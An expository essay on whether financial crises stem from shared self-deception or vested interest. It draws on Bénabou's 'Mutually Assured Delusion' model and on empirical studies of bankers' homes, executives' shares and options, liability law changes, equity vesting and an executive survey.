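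A group works on a joint project. Everybody first sees the news, which is good with probability *q* and bad otherwise. Each person then decides whether to put in effort, at a cost of *c*. Each finally receives

value of the project × [*α* × own effort + (1 − *α*) × average effort of the others],

where effort is either 0 or 1. The project's value is *G* after good news and a lower figure, *B*, after bad news. The closer *α* is to zero, the more a person's fortunes depend on everyone else.

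In Bénabou's model, people feel hope or dread while they wait for the result. He values this feeling at *s* times the payoff they expect, so people with a high *s* care a lot about having something to look forward to. They therefore have a reason to suppress bad news, by explaining it away or putting it out of mind, and to remember it later as good. They then put in effort they would have withheld if they had faced the facts.

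People in the model can't fool themselves completely, because they know their own habits. Someone who always acknowledges bad news can fully trust a memory of good news. But if he always suppresses bad news, he will remember good news whatever the news was, so he learns nothing from the memory and falls back on *q*.

Suppose that *G* is 10, *B* is −10, *q* is 90%, *c* is 1, *α* is 0.25 and *s* is 0.3. The news is bad. These are one person's total payoffs, including feelings:

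| | Everyone else faces the news | Everyone else denies it |
|---|---|---|
| He faces it | 0 | −9.75 |
| He denies it | −0.5 | −8.6 |

If everyone faces the news, the project stops and nobody gains or loses. If only one person denies it, he gains 3 from hope (0.3 × 10), spends 1 on effort and loses 2.5 through his own mistake, for a total of −0.5, so he is better off facing it.

If everyone else denies the news, they will carry on and he will lose 7.5 whatever he does. Facing the news adds 2.25 of dread, for a total of −9.75. If he denies it too, he expects 8 (90% of 10 less 10% of 10), which gives him 2.4 in hope. He then spends 1 on effort and loses the full 10, for a total of −8.6. Denial is now the better choice for him, although everyone would be far better off if they all faced the news.

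In general, leaving out discounting and any cost of suppressing the news, a person's gain from denial is

*s* × *r* × [*G* − *B* + (1 − *α*) × *λ* × *B*] − [*c* − (1 + *s*) × *α* × *B*].

Here *λ* is the proportion of other people who face the news, and *r* is how far the person trusts a memory of good news, from *q* for a habitual denier to 1 for a habitual realist. Other people's attitudes enter the formula only through *λ* × *B*. When *B* is negative, the gain from denial grows as fewer other people face the news, so denial is contagious. Bénabou calls this "Mutually Assured Delusion".

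When *B* is positive, other people's denial gives each person less reason to deny bad news. Bénabou's example is a bank's staff making ordinary mortgages in a mild recession, when the work still benefits the bank but is no longer worth the effort to each employee. If *B* were 2, a realist would get 1.5 when colleagues ignored the news and kept working, and nothing when they stopped. Their work would make the bad news easier for him to accept. This kind of optimism can be good for a group because it keeps people working when they would otherwise leave the effort to others.

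With the original figures, everyone faces bad news if *s* is below about 0.23, and everyone denies it if *s* is above about 0.35. Between those values, either outcome can last. A person who owned the whole project would bear the full loss from his own mistake, so he would face the news unless *s* was above 1.1. People who would be realistic alone can therefore deceive themselves in a group.

A greater danger sometimes ends shared denial. If *B* fell to −40, a person with *s* at 0.3 would do better to face the news even if everyone else denied it. But Bénabou finds that a greater danger can also push a realistic group into denial if its members' fortunes depend closely enough on one another.

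The model also helps explain why groups silence critics. Once people have put in the effort, a warning can't save them any of it and turns a gain of 2.4 from hope into a loss of 3 from dread, so they refuse to listen. Denial is safer at the start if people know that nobody will listen later. Before any news arrives, however, the same people would want whistleblowers protected, because denial makes them worse off on average.

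People can also avoid bad news before they receive it. Bénabou gets similar results for people who reason and remember correctly but dislike learning their fate early. If other people's ignorance exposes such a person to bigger losses, he too becomes less willing to find out. The rating agencies' refusal of Clayton's data looks like this kind of avoidance, though fear of losing business is a simpler explanation.

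### How denial passes down a hierarchy

In most firms, a manager's mistakes hurt the workers far more than their mistakes hurt her. Suppose three-quarters of a worker's payoff depends on the manager's decision and a quarter on his own effort. The table then applies to him with "the manager" in place of "everyone else", so he accepts the news if she accepts it and denies it if she denies it. Her attitude depends mainly on her own stakes, so beliefs pass from the manager to the workers.

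Her contract can therefore affect what the whole firm believes. Suppose she has the same *s* of 0.3, gains 10 if the project is good and loses 10 if it is bad, and the workers' small effect on her is ignored. Denying bad news would add 3 in hope but subtract 11 in effort and losses, so she accepts the news. If her contract caps her loss at 1, denial adds roughly 2.7 in hope and subtracts only 2, so she denies the news. The workers sincerely adopt her belief, although no cap protects them.

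Subordinates might instead be pretending to agree because they fear the boss. Bénabou answers that people who only pretend should act on their real views in private, for instance when they invest, and that in many corporate failures they did not. He also notes that leaders have ignored credible warnings given in confidence, including one that an Enron vice-president sent to the company's chief executive. Another way to tell pretence from shared denial is to see how workers react when a firm replaces a leader in denial with a realist. Workers who had been pretending would say they had known all along, while those who had shared the denial would be learning something new.

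### Market frenzies

Bénabou shows how a falling price, which normally discourages buying, can strengthen denial among investors who already own a lot of something they can't easily sell. For example, an investor holds nine unfinished houses and can build a tenth for 8. He had expected to sell each for 10, but bad news arrives. Houses will now sell for 6 if other investors stop building, or for 2 if they carry on and create a glut.

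The other investors' building adds 4 to what he would lose on a tenth house and 36 to the loss on the nine he already has. If he faces the news, he must admit the loss on those nine to himself. With *s* at 0.3, successful denial spares him 10.8 of extra dread, which is more than the extra 4 he would lose on the tenth house, so he is more inclined to build than when others were being sensible. Bénabou finds that if existing holdings are large enough compared with new investment, investment in the same market can either stop after bad news or continue into a deep crash.

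Abreu and Brunnermeier's traders know that the price is too high and need a market where they can sell quickly. Bénabou's investors are stuck with what they own and persuade themselves that it is sound. The mortgage securities of 2007 fit his description better in this respect. He cites figures showing that assets with readily available market prices made up only 36% of Lehman Brothers' balance sheet and 18% of Bear Stearns'. Regulators can also persuade themselves that the assets are sound, because once they can no longer prevent a large crash if the bad news is true, their careers depend on its being false.

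### The interest behind the belief

In Bénabou's model, people who deny the danger are sincere, but they deny it because it would hurt them. Someone with nothing at stake would have no reason to deny it. The model therefore describes motivated belief, which differs here from ordinary vested interest because people gain some hope while they wait but may lose badly.

For the same reason, pay that falls when a person makes mistakes encourages him to be realistic, but pay that falls when other people make mistakes encourages denial if he can't leave or sell. Company shares do both, though for a junior employee of a large bank they mostly encourage denial, since his own decisions hardly affect the share price. A firm that pays everyone in shares to align their interests could therefore make its staff less willing to hear bad news. Prince's large holding of Citigroup stock gave him a reason to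 want good news as well as a reason to be careful, though this doesn't show that he suppressed anything.

Self-deception can also do little harm. Brunnermeier and Parker (2005), in *Optimal Expectations*, point out that a little optimism usually improves how people feel by more than it harms their decisions. In the running example, if the true risk were 5%, the gamble would be worth 9, so an owner who convinced himself the risk was 4% and took the gamble would give up only 1. If the true risk were 10%, the same belief would cost him 12. Their argument helps explain small errors, but large ones need a stronger motive or, as in Bénabou's model, pressure from other people's denial.

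Bénabou's account would fail if insiders had quietly sold while reassuring others, or if people with the same information but no stake had been just as optimistic. Bénabou cites laboratory evidence that people's stakes bias their predictions, but wrote in 2013 that nobody had yet formally studied motivated belief across a whole firm or market. Because *s* is hard to measure, a defender of the model could explain almost any disaster afterwards by assuming that *s* was high enough. A more demanding test is whether people become more prone to denial when their colleagues' optimism harms them and less prone when it helps them. Neither selection nor cascades predict that difference.

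## What insiders did with their own money

Researchers have looked at what bankers and investors did with their own houses, shares and stock options in the years before a crash to find out whether they expected it. Beliefs are harder to fake in these choices than in testimony, because a person who buys the wrong asset loses money.

However, a purchase shows only roughly how likely the buyer thought a crash was. Suppose that in 2005 a mortgage trader considers buying a second home for $800,000. Using it is worth $24,000 a year more to him than the interest, tax and upkeep. A crash would cut the price by 30%, or $240,000. If he expects prices to stay flat without a crash, he buys as long as he thinks the chance of a crash in the coming year is below 10%. If he expects them to rise by 5% without a crash, he buys as long as he thinks the chance is below about 23%.

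A manager who bought a house probably did not think a crash was both likely and close, but he may still have thought the danger was serious. The firm in the running example should refuse its gamble once the chance of the loss passes about 4.5%. A manager who put that chance at 7% could buy the house and still know that his firm was making a bad bet.

### The homes of mortgage managers

Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, tested whether people who worked with mortgage securities knew that a large housing crash was likely and imminent. They chose mid-level managers, whose job was to understand what the securities were worth. People at this level also wrote most of the emails, later released in lawsuits, in which bankers called these products garbage. The researchers looked at the managers' homes instead of their company shares because loyalty can stop employees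 from selling their employer's stock.

The researchers took names from the public list of people registered for the securitisation industry's largest conference, held in Las Vegas in early 2006. They sampled 613 of the 1,760 names, giving extra weight to firms at the centre of the crisis, and dropped people who worked outside mortgages or whom they couldn't identify in property records. This left 400 managers at firms such as Wells Fargo, Washington Mutual and Citigroup. Deeds and tax records showed which homes each manager had owned between 2000 and 2010.

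Many Americans were buying houses, so the managers' purchases mean little without a comparison. One control group was 400 analysts who followed the shares of large companies other than homebuilders. They worked for similar firms and their pay also rose during the boom, but they had no special knowledge of mortgages. The other was 400 lawyers outside property law, matched to the managers by age and location.

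Managers who expected a housing crash might still have kept their homes, because moving is expensive and nobody can predict exactly when a crash will come. A better test of their beliefs is whether they avoided buying in 2004–2006. Cheng and colleagues focused on homeowners who bought an additional home or moved to a more expensive one, because people often buy a first home for family reasons, whatever they think of the market.

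| Transactions per 100 homeowners | Mortgage managers | Share analysts | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sold a home without replacing it, 2004 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| 2005 | 2.4 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
| 2006 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 1.9 |
| Bought a second home or a more expensive one, 2004 | 9.7 | 8.1 | 5.4 |
| 2005 | 12.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| 2006 | 7.3 | 6.5 | 6.2 |

The managers did not sell more than the analysts in any of these years, and they bought more than both other groups in all three. Most of the yearly differences are small enough to be due to chance. The clearest difference was in 2005, when the managers made 6.8 more purchases per 100 homeowners than the analysts, after adjusting for age and for how many people already owned several homes. So the evidence that managers were no more cautious than outsiders is stronger than the evidence that they were more reckless.

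They were also least cautious where the bubble was largest. House prices in Los Angeles rose by more than 170% between 2000 and 2006, against about 110% in New York. In 2004–2005, managers bought more homes than analysts in both regions, but the gap was much wider among those with homes in Southern California than among those in New York. The Californian comparison included only 52 people, so the size of this difference is uncertain.

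#### Other explanations for the purchases

There is little evidence that the managers foresaw the crash and arranged for their lenders to bear the loss. A buyer with that plan would borrow as much as possible, preferably in a state where the lender can't pursue the borrower's other assets after a default. The typical manager borrowed about 80% of the price, like everyone else, and the managers showed little sign of favouring such states.

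They might also have been spending their bonuses on houses they wanted to live in. The average income of managers who bought homes rose from $246,000 in 2000–2003 to $339,000 in 2004–2006. If they had known that this income depended on a bubble, they should have bought cheaper homes relative to it. The average price rose from 3.2 to 3.4 times income, about the same change as among the analysts. The income figures come from mortgage applications and are rough. But in 2007 and 2008 the managers were also quicker than the other groups to sell homes they had bought in the boom, and those who lost their jobs did much of the selling. The managers seem more likely to have overestimated their future earnings than to have bought homes to enjoy for decades.

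The managers' trading also lost them money overall. Cheng and colleagues compared the returns on each person's housing investments from 2000 to 2010 with what that person would have earned by keeping only the homes owned at the start. Trading reduced the managers' returns by 3.8 percentage points and those of the analysts and lawyers by 2.0 points each. The managers' loss is statistically different from the analysts' but not from the lawyers'. If the managers were trying to profit from the boom and sell before prices fell, most of them failed.

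Managers on the "sell side", who created and sold mortgage securities, lost 7.2 points through trading, while those on the "buy side", who invested in them, lost only 1.6. If the sellers had knowingly passed bad products to naive buyers, they should have been the first to protect themselves. Managers at the firms whose shares fell furthest in the crisis also did worse with their own homes than managers at the firms that did best.

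Motivated belief would explain this well, since the people with the most to gain from a rising market were the most confident in it. Selection would too, if optimists were more likely to take these jobs and firms were more likely to hire them. Part of the sellers' poor return came from where they already owned homes in 2000, which has little to do with what they learned later.

### Housing bears with big houses

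Some people who certainly expected trouble also bought expensive homes. Fortune's *Even housing bears bought big homes before the crash* lists several. John Paulson, a hedge fund manager who became famous for betting against the housing market, paid nearly $15 million for a Manhattan townhouse in 2004 and $12.8 million for a house in Southampton in 2006. Steve Eisman, another investor who bet on a crash, bought a Park Avenue apartment for nearly $7 million eight months before Lehman Brothers collapsed. He never lived in it and sold it two and a half years later for just over $5 million.

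These cases show that a person can expect a crash and still buy a house. But Paulson was unusual because his fund would gain far more from a crash than he would lose on his houses. A mid-level mortgage manager who bought a second home was adding to a risk he already had, since he could also lose his job in a crash. The objection also doesn't explain why managers bought more than analysts with similar careers, unless we assume that the managers knew a crash was coming and had another reason to buy that the analysts lacked.

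A manager might have made a smaller version of Paulson's bet in his own brokerage account. Cheng and colleagues can't rule this out because they could not see people's other investments. They point out that betting directly against house prices was hard, and that betting against homebuilders' shares was costly and only a rough substitute.

The evidence is also limited because the managers did not have subprime mortgages themselves. They might have known that lenders were giving bad loans to poor borrowers without expecting house prices to fall across the country, a distinction Cheng makes in Tuck School of Business' *What the Bankers Knew*. The distinction matters because a great deal of evidence shows that lenders who intended to sell their loans checked borrowers less carefully. Cheng and colleagues do not dispute this, but conclude that if Wall Street helped to lower lending standards,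 it did so without expecting a wider crash. Bankers could therefore have known that the loans were bad but thought them less dangerous because they were optimistic about the housing market.

The averages can also hide a well-informed minority, and a bank can do a lot of damage if a few such people run important desks. Suppose one manager in ten had foreseen the crash and bought nothing in 2005, while the other nine bought at the rate in the table. The group's rate would have fallen only from 12.1 to 10.9 per 100, still well above the analysts' 7.0. Some people did at least talk about a bubble. The working-paper version of *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2013) mentions a trader's 2005 parody of "Ice Ice Baby" that surfaced in a lawsuit against Deutsche Bank. In it, the trader urged the bank to keep issuing mortgage securities "even if the housing bubble looms".

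### Chief executives' shares

Chief executives, unlike mid-level managers, decided how much risk the whole bank took. In *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2010) examined what the chief executives of 98 large American banks owned at the end of 2006 and what happened to those holdings.

The median chief executive held shares and options in his bank worth $35.6 million, about eight times his pay for the year. More than three-quarters of the chief executives reported no share sales in 2007 and 2008. Insiders can use contracts to protect themselves against a fall in their company's shares, but the law requires them to report these contracts. Fahlenbrach and Stulz searched for such reports and found none. Chief executives lost an average of $31.5 million on their shares by the end of 2008, though a few very large losses raise that average, and the median loss was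 $5.1 million.

The banks whose chief executives had the most at stake did worse than other banks, though they should have done better if bad incentives had caused the losses. Fahlenbrach and Stulz measured each chief executive's stake by how many dollars he would gain if the share price rose by 1%. A stake one standard deviation larger went with share returns 9.6 percentage points lower between July 2007 and December 2008. Large cash bonuses did not predict worse returns after accounting for other differences between banks. Fahlenbrach and Stulz suggest that chief executives who cared most about their shareholders took risks that looked profitable and turned out badly.

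This result has other possible explanations. A chief executive's stake may have been worth so much at the end of 2006 because his bank had taken large risks during the boom and its share price had soared. When Fahlenbrach and Stulz measured the stake as a percentage of the bank's shares, which avoids much of this problem, it had no statistically significant relation to share returns. Limited liability also meant that a chief executive who acted for his shareholders was not necessarily protecting the bank.

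### The money taken out beforehand

James Cayne of Bear Stearns and Richard Fuld of Lehman Brothers had the two largest holdings in Fahlenbrach and Stulz's sample. Each lost more than $900 million on paper between early 2007 and his firm's collapse in 2008. Several commentators took this as proof that their pay had not led them to take excessive risks.

Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010), in *The Wages of Failure*, objected that the commentators were ignoring the money the two men had already received. They added up the cash bonuses and share sales of the top five executives at each firm from 2000 to 2008. The executives at Bear Stearns received about $1.4 billion and those at Lehman about $1 billion. Their holdings at the start of the period were worth roughly $800 million and $600 million, so both groups ended it richer despite the collapse. Shareholders who kept their shares throughout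 lost most of their money.

| Millions of 2009 dollars | Cayne (Bear Stearns) | Fuld (Lehman) |
|---|---|---|
| Holdings at the start of 2000 | 360 | 301 |
| Cash bonuses, 2000–2008 | 88 | 62 |
| Net proceeds from shares and options, 2000–2008 | 289 | 461 |
| Left after the collapse | 12 | 0 |
| Gain over the starting value | 28 | 222 |

(The last row comes from subtracting the unrounded totals. Salaries are left out.)

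Cayne did little better than break even over nine years, while Fuld made a large profit. Both would have been far richer if their firms had survived. But neither firm could take back bonuses it had paid on profits that later disappeared, so executives had a reason to seek short-term profits even at the risk of eventual disaster.

Bebchuk and colleagues agree with Fahlenbrach and Stulz that the executives did not see the collapse coming, because if they had, they would have sold everything they could. Bebchuk and colleagues also acknowledge that they have not shown that incentives changed anyone's decisions.

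### Why the same shares support both views

Fahlenbrach and Stulz ask whether executives expected a crash in 2007. Bebchuk and colleagues ask whether, in earlier years, executives had reason to accept some risk of a crash at an unknown date. An executive who did not expect a crash in 2007 could still have had reason to accept that risk earlier.

A bank's chief executive might have to keep $60 million in shares during his last year before retirement. A risky strategy would let him take out $10 million that year in bonuses and sales of other shares, while a safe strategy would let him take out $3 million. The risky strategy has a 10% chance of destroying the bank at the end of the year and making the shares he kept worthless. That costs him $6 million on average and leaves him a net gain of $4 million, so he prefers it to the safe strategy. If the bank then fails, a researcher will find him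 with worthless shares that had been worth $60 million and may conclude that he never saw the danger, even though he knew the exact odds.

This argument depends on the chief executive having to keep his shares. If he could sell them freely, he would take the cash and avoid the risk. Fahlenbrach and Stulz note that companies with ownership rules typically required chief executives to hold shares worth three to five times their salary, whereas the median bank chief executive held more than 25 times his. Many had also kept options they could have exercised. This is fairly good evidence that they thought their shares were a reasonable investment, though a chief executive who suddenly sold most of his stock would have alarmed investors and perhaps lost his job.

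Regular sales are not good evidence of fear either, because banks paid executives partly in shares, and a sensible person with most of his wealth in one company sells some of it whatever he expects the shares to do. A better test is whether executives sold more at the banks that later did worst.

Akin, Marín and Peydró (2020), in *Anticipation of the Financial Crisis*, compared insiders' share sales at American banks before mid-2006, when house prices peaked, with how the banks did in the crisis. Banks whose top five executives had sold more did worse. Among banks with high exposure to the property boom, share returns were about 13 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in those sales. Sales by independent directors and more junior officers had no clear relation to later returns. Akin and colleagues conclude that the top executives understood the risks they were taking.

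Their finding is the best evidence from share sales for vested interest, because it links the people with the most control to the banks with the worst outcomes. Fahlenbrach and Stulz could have missed it because they studied sales from 2007 onwards. But executives at the banks that grew fastest may have had the most shares to sell and the strongest reason to diversify, so they could have sold heavily while still believing in their banks.

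Cziraki (2018), in *Trading by Bank Insiders before and during the 2007–2008 Financial Crisis*, found that insiders at banks with high exposure to housing began to sell more stock than insiders at other banks from the middle of 2006, when house prices first fell. This suggests that some of them changed their minds as the evidence changed, as the shared-belief account predicts, and that they had doubts well before the public understood the danger.

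### Options held too long

Chief executives' options can be better evidence of their confidence than their shares. An option gives its owner the right to buy shares at a fixed price, usually for up to ten years. An executive already depends on the company for his salary and reputation, and he can't sell the option. So once the share price is well above the fixed price, he would normally do best to exercise the option, sell the shares and invest the money elsewhere. If he keeps waiting, he probably expects the share price to keep rising.

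*CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment* (Malmendier and Tate, 2005) identified overconfident chief executives at 477 large American companies between 1980 and 1994, partly by when they exercised their stock options. One measure picks out those who kept an option until its final year even though the share price was at least 40% above the price the option let them pay. On average, they earned no more by waiting than they would have by exercising earlier and buying a stock market index, which suggests that they were not acting on good inside information.

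Malmendier and Tate then compared these private choices with what the same people did for their companies. In *Who Makes Acquisitions?* (2008), they found that overconfident chief executives had 65% higher odds of buying another company. Investors also reacted worse to their deals, with the buyer's share price falling by an average of 0.9% around the announcement, compared with 0.12% for other chief executives' deals. The overconfident executives' deals may well be examples of the hubris Roll described, because these executives were risking their own money on the same optimism.

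The study of mortgage managers' homes lacks this link between private and company decisions. It shows what the managers believed, but not whether their beliefs led them to take more risk at work. Ho and colleagues (2016), in *CEO Overconfidence and Financial Crisis*, applied a similar measure to American banks from 1994 to 2009. Banks with overconfident chief executives were more likely to relax their lending standards and borrow more before a crisis, and they suffered more during it.

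An executive may also keep options because he tolerates risk well or wants to impress investors. Malmendier and Tate tested such alternatives and thought overconfidence explained the behavior best. But their measure can't show where the confidence came from, and either years of success or years of being paid for optimism could produce it.

### Investors who knew and bought anyway

In Abreu and Brunnermeier's model, traders ride a bubble by holding an asset they know is overpriced, so their holdings alone are misleading evidence of what they believe.

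Brunnermeier and Nagel (2004), in *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble*, studied the shareholdings of 53 hedge fund managers between 1998 and 2000. As technology shares soared, these managers held proportionally more of them than the market as a whole did, which made them look like believers in the boom. But their technology holdings relative to the market peaked in September 1999, about six months before technology prices did. They also tended to reduce their holdings of individual shares before those shares collapsed, and so avoided much of the crash.

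Staying out of technology shares hurt some managers. Julian Robertson's Tiger Management avoided them, lost clients as it fell behind its rivals, and announced in March 2000, as the market was peaking, that it would close. Stanley Druckenmiller, who managed money for George Soros, bought technology shares and held them too long. He later said, "We thought it was the eighth inning, and it was the ninth." He had recognised that the boom would end but misjudged when.

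Hedge fund managers handle clients' money, so fear of losing clients could explain some of this behaviour. *Riding the South Sea Bubble* (Temin and Voth, 2004) describes trading by Hoare's Bank, a private London bank owned by its partners, where that explanation doesn't apply. In 1720, shares in the South Sea Company, which had taken over much of Britain's government debt, rose roughly eightfold in about six months and then lost most of their value by the end of the year. The bank traded the shares throughout and made about £28,000.

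Temin and Voth argue that the partners knew the price was too high. They cite, among other evidence, the bank's caution about accepting South Sea shares as security for customers' loans while it was buying the shares for itself. That caution is a useful sign of what the partners believed, because a lender depends on what the security will be worth later, whereas a trader only needs to find a buyer before the price falls.

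Hoare's Bank did not make a self-damaging choice if its partners had good reason to think they could sell in time. The mortgage managers' purchases look different because the managers did not sell before the crash and did worse than if they had never traded. They may have misjudged the timing, as Druckenmiller did, but this is less plausible for a large group buying houses, which take months to sell, than for a trader who can sell shares in a day.

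### What personal investments can and cannot separate

Insiders might also hold bad investments to win clients' trust, as when an adviser buys the expensive funds he sells. *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2021) tested this with Canadian financial advisers and their clients. The advisers traded too often, chased recent gains and bought costly funds, both for clients and for themselves. They continued after leaving the industry, when they had no clients to impress. Their advice was bad for clients and profitable for the advisers, but most of them seem to have believed it.

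A researcher who knew only about the commissions would have blamed a vested interest. Personal investments are most useful for correcting this kind of mistake. They make it unlikely that the typical mortgage manager of 2005 privately expected a crash while telling customers that all was well. They are less useful for judging top executives, whose share sales are mixed evidence, or anyone who thought disaster was possible but not likely. Accepting a 7% risk can ruin a bank, but an employee who knows the risk is 7% has little reason to sell his house.

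Personal investments also can't show why someone holds a sincere belief. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that managers would also have looked unaware if badly designed pay had distorted their beliefs. Managers who sold mortgage securities had heavier losses, which hints at such an effect, but they had chosen their jobs and may already have been more optimistic. To find out whether pay produced the optimism, researchers need cases in which someone other than the managers changed it.

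## What happens when pay or personal liability changes

The clearest test of vested interest is an event that changes what decision-makers stand to gain or lose but gives them no new information about the danger. If they then take more risk, a mistaken view of the odds can't be the whole reason. The event must also come from outside the firm, because pay and risk can move together even when pay doesn't affect anyone's decisions. For example, a board may give its chief executive more shares because it already plans a risky strategy, or an optimistic executive may ask for shares because he expects them to rise.

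The manager in the running example receives 5% of any profit and gambles as long as a disaster would cost him less than $4 million. Suppose he has $3 million and his wife has another $3 million. If the firm's creditors can take both sums, he refuses the gamble. If a new law protects his wife's money, he can lose only $3 million, so he accepts. A manager who wrongly puts the chance of disaster at 1% would accept before and after the law, since only a loss of $49 million or more would deter him.

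The test can't distinguish vested interest from motivated belief, because a manager with less to lose may also find it easier to persuade himself that the danger is small, though his interest has changed his decision in either case.

### Bankers and their wives' property

In the nineteenth century, New England states began to let married women hold property of their own. Previously, a husband took control of most of the property his wife brought to the marriage, and his creditors could pursue it. The change mattered to bankers because many bank shareholders, including managers who held shares, had "double liability". If the bank failed, they lost their shares and also had to pay its creditors up to the shares' face value.

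*For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) uses these laws to study banks between 1867 and 1880. The laws reduced the liability of bankers who married after the laws took effect, but not of those who had married earlier. The study could therefore compare banks in the same region and period whose managers had different amounts to lose.

A change in the law reduced the personal liability of bankers who married after it. Their banks borrowed more relative to their capital, took longer to recognise losses, and made more risky and fraudulent loans. They also lost more capital and deposits during the long depression that began in 1873. The differences were greatest for the bankers whose liability had fallen the most.

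Wedding dates are useful for this comparison because few men would have chosen one with a future bank failure in mind. The dates aren't quite random, since managers who married later were probably younger and less experienced. But inexperience alone wouldn't explain why the effects were larger for bankers who had escaped more liability. It is harder to rule out that men who liked risk had more reason to marry rich women once the law protected the women's money.

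The fraudulent loans are hard to explain by shared belief, because a banker who commits fraud knows he is doing something wrong. The late recognition of losses is more ambiguous, because a banker may be hiding a loss he knows about or putting off admitting it to himself.

Koudijs and colleagues found no evidence that limiting bankers' liability increased firms' investment in the surrounding counties. The extra risk might have been worthwhile for the region if it had financed useful businesses.

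*Extended Liability at Early American Banks* reports that banks' leverage (their borrowing relative to their capital) changed when New York and Pennsylvania moved bank shareholders from limited to double liability. Banks also tended to have fewer owners under double liability, so some of the change in leverage may have come from different people owning the banks rather than from the same owners becoming more careful.

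### Shares that vest on a schedule

Modern executives rarely have to pay a failed company's creditors, but their incentives still change on dates set long in advance. Companies often pay chief executives partly in shares and options that they can't sell or use until a set date, when they "vest". Executives tend to sell some shares when they vest, to spread their risk or pay tax, so a chief executive whose shares are about to vest has more reason to care about the current price. Stein's model predicts that managers with this concern will sacrifice later profits.

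Edmans, Fang and Lewellen (2016), in *Equity Vesting and Investment*, tested this prediction on American companies between 2006 and 2010. They used the dates when executives' shares vested rather than the number of shares executives sold, because an executive with bad news about his company might both sell his shares and cut investment. Companies usually set vesting dates when they grant the shares, which typically take three to five years to vest in full, so the dates are unlikely to reflect recent news about the company.

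The researchers compared each company with itself in different quarters. On average, shares and options worth $785,000 vested in a quarter, but nothing vested in 62% of quarters. When the amount vesting was one standard deviation higher, the chief executive sold about $140,000 more in shares, and the company's investment in research, buildings and equipment grew more slowly. The annualised slowdown was 0.2% of the company's assets, or about 11% of the average rate of investment. For the median company, with assets of $856 million, that was about $1.8 million a year.

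Companies invest less when their chief executives have more equity to sell, but the cuts might be good for shareholders. Chief executives may usually spend too much, and a closer interest in the share price may make them drop bad projects. But Edmans and colleagues found no sign of a wider drive for efficiency, since sales growth and operating costs relative to sales did not change. Investment partly recovered over the next three quarters, though not on every measure. Companies therefore seem to have postponed some worthwhile projects, which costs shareholders less than abandoning them.

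The result held when the researchers counted only shares and options granted at least two years earlier. This makes it less likely that boards had scheduled shares to vest when they expected fewer good projects, because they would have had to predict the right quarter years ahead. The result also held when the researchers left out grants that vest once a company meets a performance target. They needed to check this because cutting investment can raise profits and so trigger the vesting.

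A second study, Ladika and Sautner's *Managerial Short-Termism and Investment*, looked at a change in American accounting rules that led some companies to let their executives' options vest early. The change had nothing to do with how promising any company's projects were. The study found that chief executives whose vesting periods became shorter spent less on long-term investment.

Vesting also affects larger decisions. Edmans, Fang and Huang (2022), in *The Long-Term Consequences of Short-Term Incentives*, found that companies were more likely to buy back their own shares or announce a takeover when more of the chief executive's equity was vesting. Returns were worse over the two to three years after these buybacks and the four years after these takeovers. The companies also later wrote down more of what they had paid for these acquisitions. Roll's hubris hypothesis attributes bad takeovers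 to overconfidence, but it doesn't explain why they would be more likely when equity is vesting, since a chief executive has no obvious reason to become more overconfident in the quarter when his shares vest.

#### What the chief executive gains

Chief executives have only a short time to profit from an investment cut, because the company reports the higher earnings after the quarter has ended. Edmans, Fang and Lewellen found that companies were more likely to announce good news about expected earnings in quarters when more equity vested. These announcements raised the share price by an average of 2.5%, and chief executives concentrated their sales in the days that followed. They sold an average of about $958,000 in shares within 20 trading days of such an announcement, so the price increase earned them roughly $24,000 more.

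A gain of $24,000 seems small for a chief executive, but the researchers note that people have broken the law for similar amounts. In the 1980s, the median gain from illegal insider trading was about $35,000 per security in 2008 dollars. The $24,000 also excludes any gain from other ways of spreading good news.

Chief executives in the sample also held an average of $5.7 million in unvested equity. If the share price fell by about 0.4% and didn't recover, they would lose as much on this equity as they gained from the announcement. If a chief executive knew that a decision had a 10% chance of making his unvested equity worthless, his expected loss would be more than $500,000. Gains on this scale therefore give him reason to make cuts that do little lasting harm, but they can't explain why he would knowingly risk ruin. The executives of Bear Stearns and Lehman, however, took out far more.

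### What finance executives admit

Vesting studies infer an executive's motive from the timing of the cuts, but Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) asked executives directly. For *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, they surveyed and interviewed more than 400, mostly chief financial officers, and 78% said they would give up economic value for smoother earnings.

About 80% of the executives surveyed said their company might cut spending on things such as research, advertising and maintenance if it seemed likely to miss its earnings target near the end of a quarter, and 55% said it might delay a new project even at a small loss of value. Only 8% said it might change its accounting assumptions, although the question covered only legal choices. The survey took place after the Enron scandal, when executives may have been especially nervous about accounting.

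Judging by their answers, executives had more at stake in meeting targets than bonuses. Among those at public companies, 82% agreed that meeting targets helped the share price and 77% that it helped managers' reputations, but only 40% that it helped employees earn bonuses. One executive said, "I miss the target, I'm out of a job." Graham and colleagues acknowledge that executives may find it less embarrassing to admit caring about the share price than about a bonus.

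Most executives thought they were making the right choice because they believed investors would treat a small miss as evidence of hidden problems, and that the turmoil would hurt the company more than delaying a project would. This is a shared belief about the alternatives, much like Prince's view that no bank could stop lending alone. An executive who delays a project damages his company only if that belief is wrong and investors would accept a good explanation for the miss. Some of the executives interviewed said that investors reacted less harshly when a company could explain the miss or still expected to meet its annual forecast.

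A survey can reveal reasoning like this, which investment figures can't. But executives may repeat what they learned at business school, and they may not act as they say they would. Only 10.4% of those approached responded, and they may not have been typical. Any reluctance to admit bad behaviour would make the survey understate it, while a question about a hypothetical target could make small sacrifices sound more routine than they are.

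*Value Destruction and Financial Reporting Decisions* (2006), a later article by the same researchers, claimed that companies trying to hit earnings targets destroyed more value than recent high-profile frauds had. This claim is much stronger than the percentages alone can support, because they show only how many executives would sacrifice value. The executives described the sacrifices they would make to meet analysts' expectations as small or moderate.

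### Whether the stock market is responsible

The survey also contains evidence that executives behave this way even without stock-market pressure. Forty-six responses came from private companies, and their executives were about as willing as those at public companies to cut spending (86% against 80%) and to delay projects (59% against 55%).

Executives at private companies gave different reasons for wanting to meet targets. Only 39% mentioned the share price, but 63% mentioned bonuses and 70% mentioned loan covenants, the conditions a borrower has to meet. At public companies, 27% mentioned covenants. Taking a company off the stock market may therefore replace pressure from shareholders with pressure from lenders, though 46 companies are too few to be sure.

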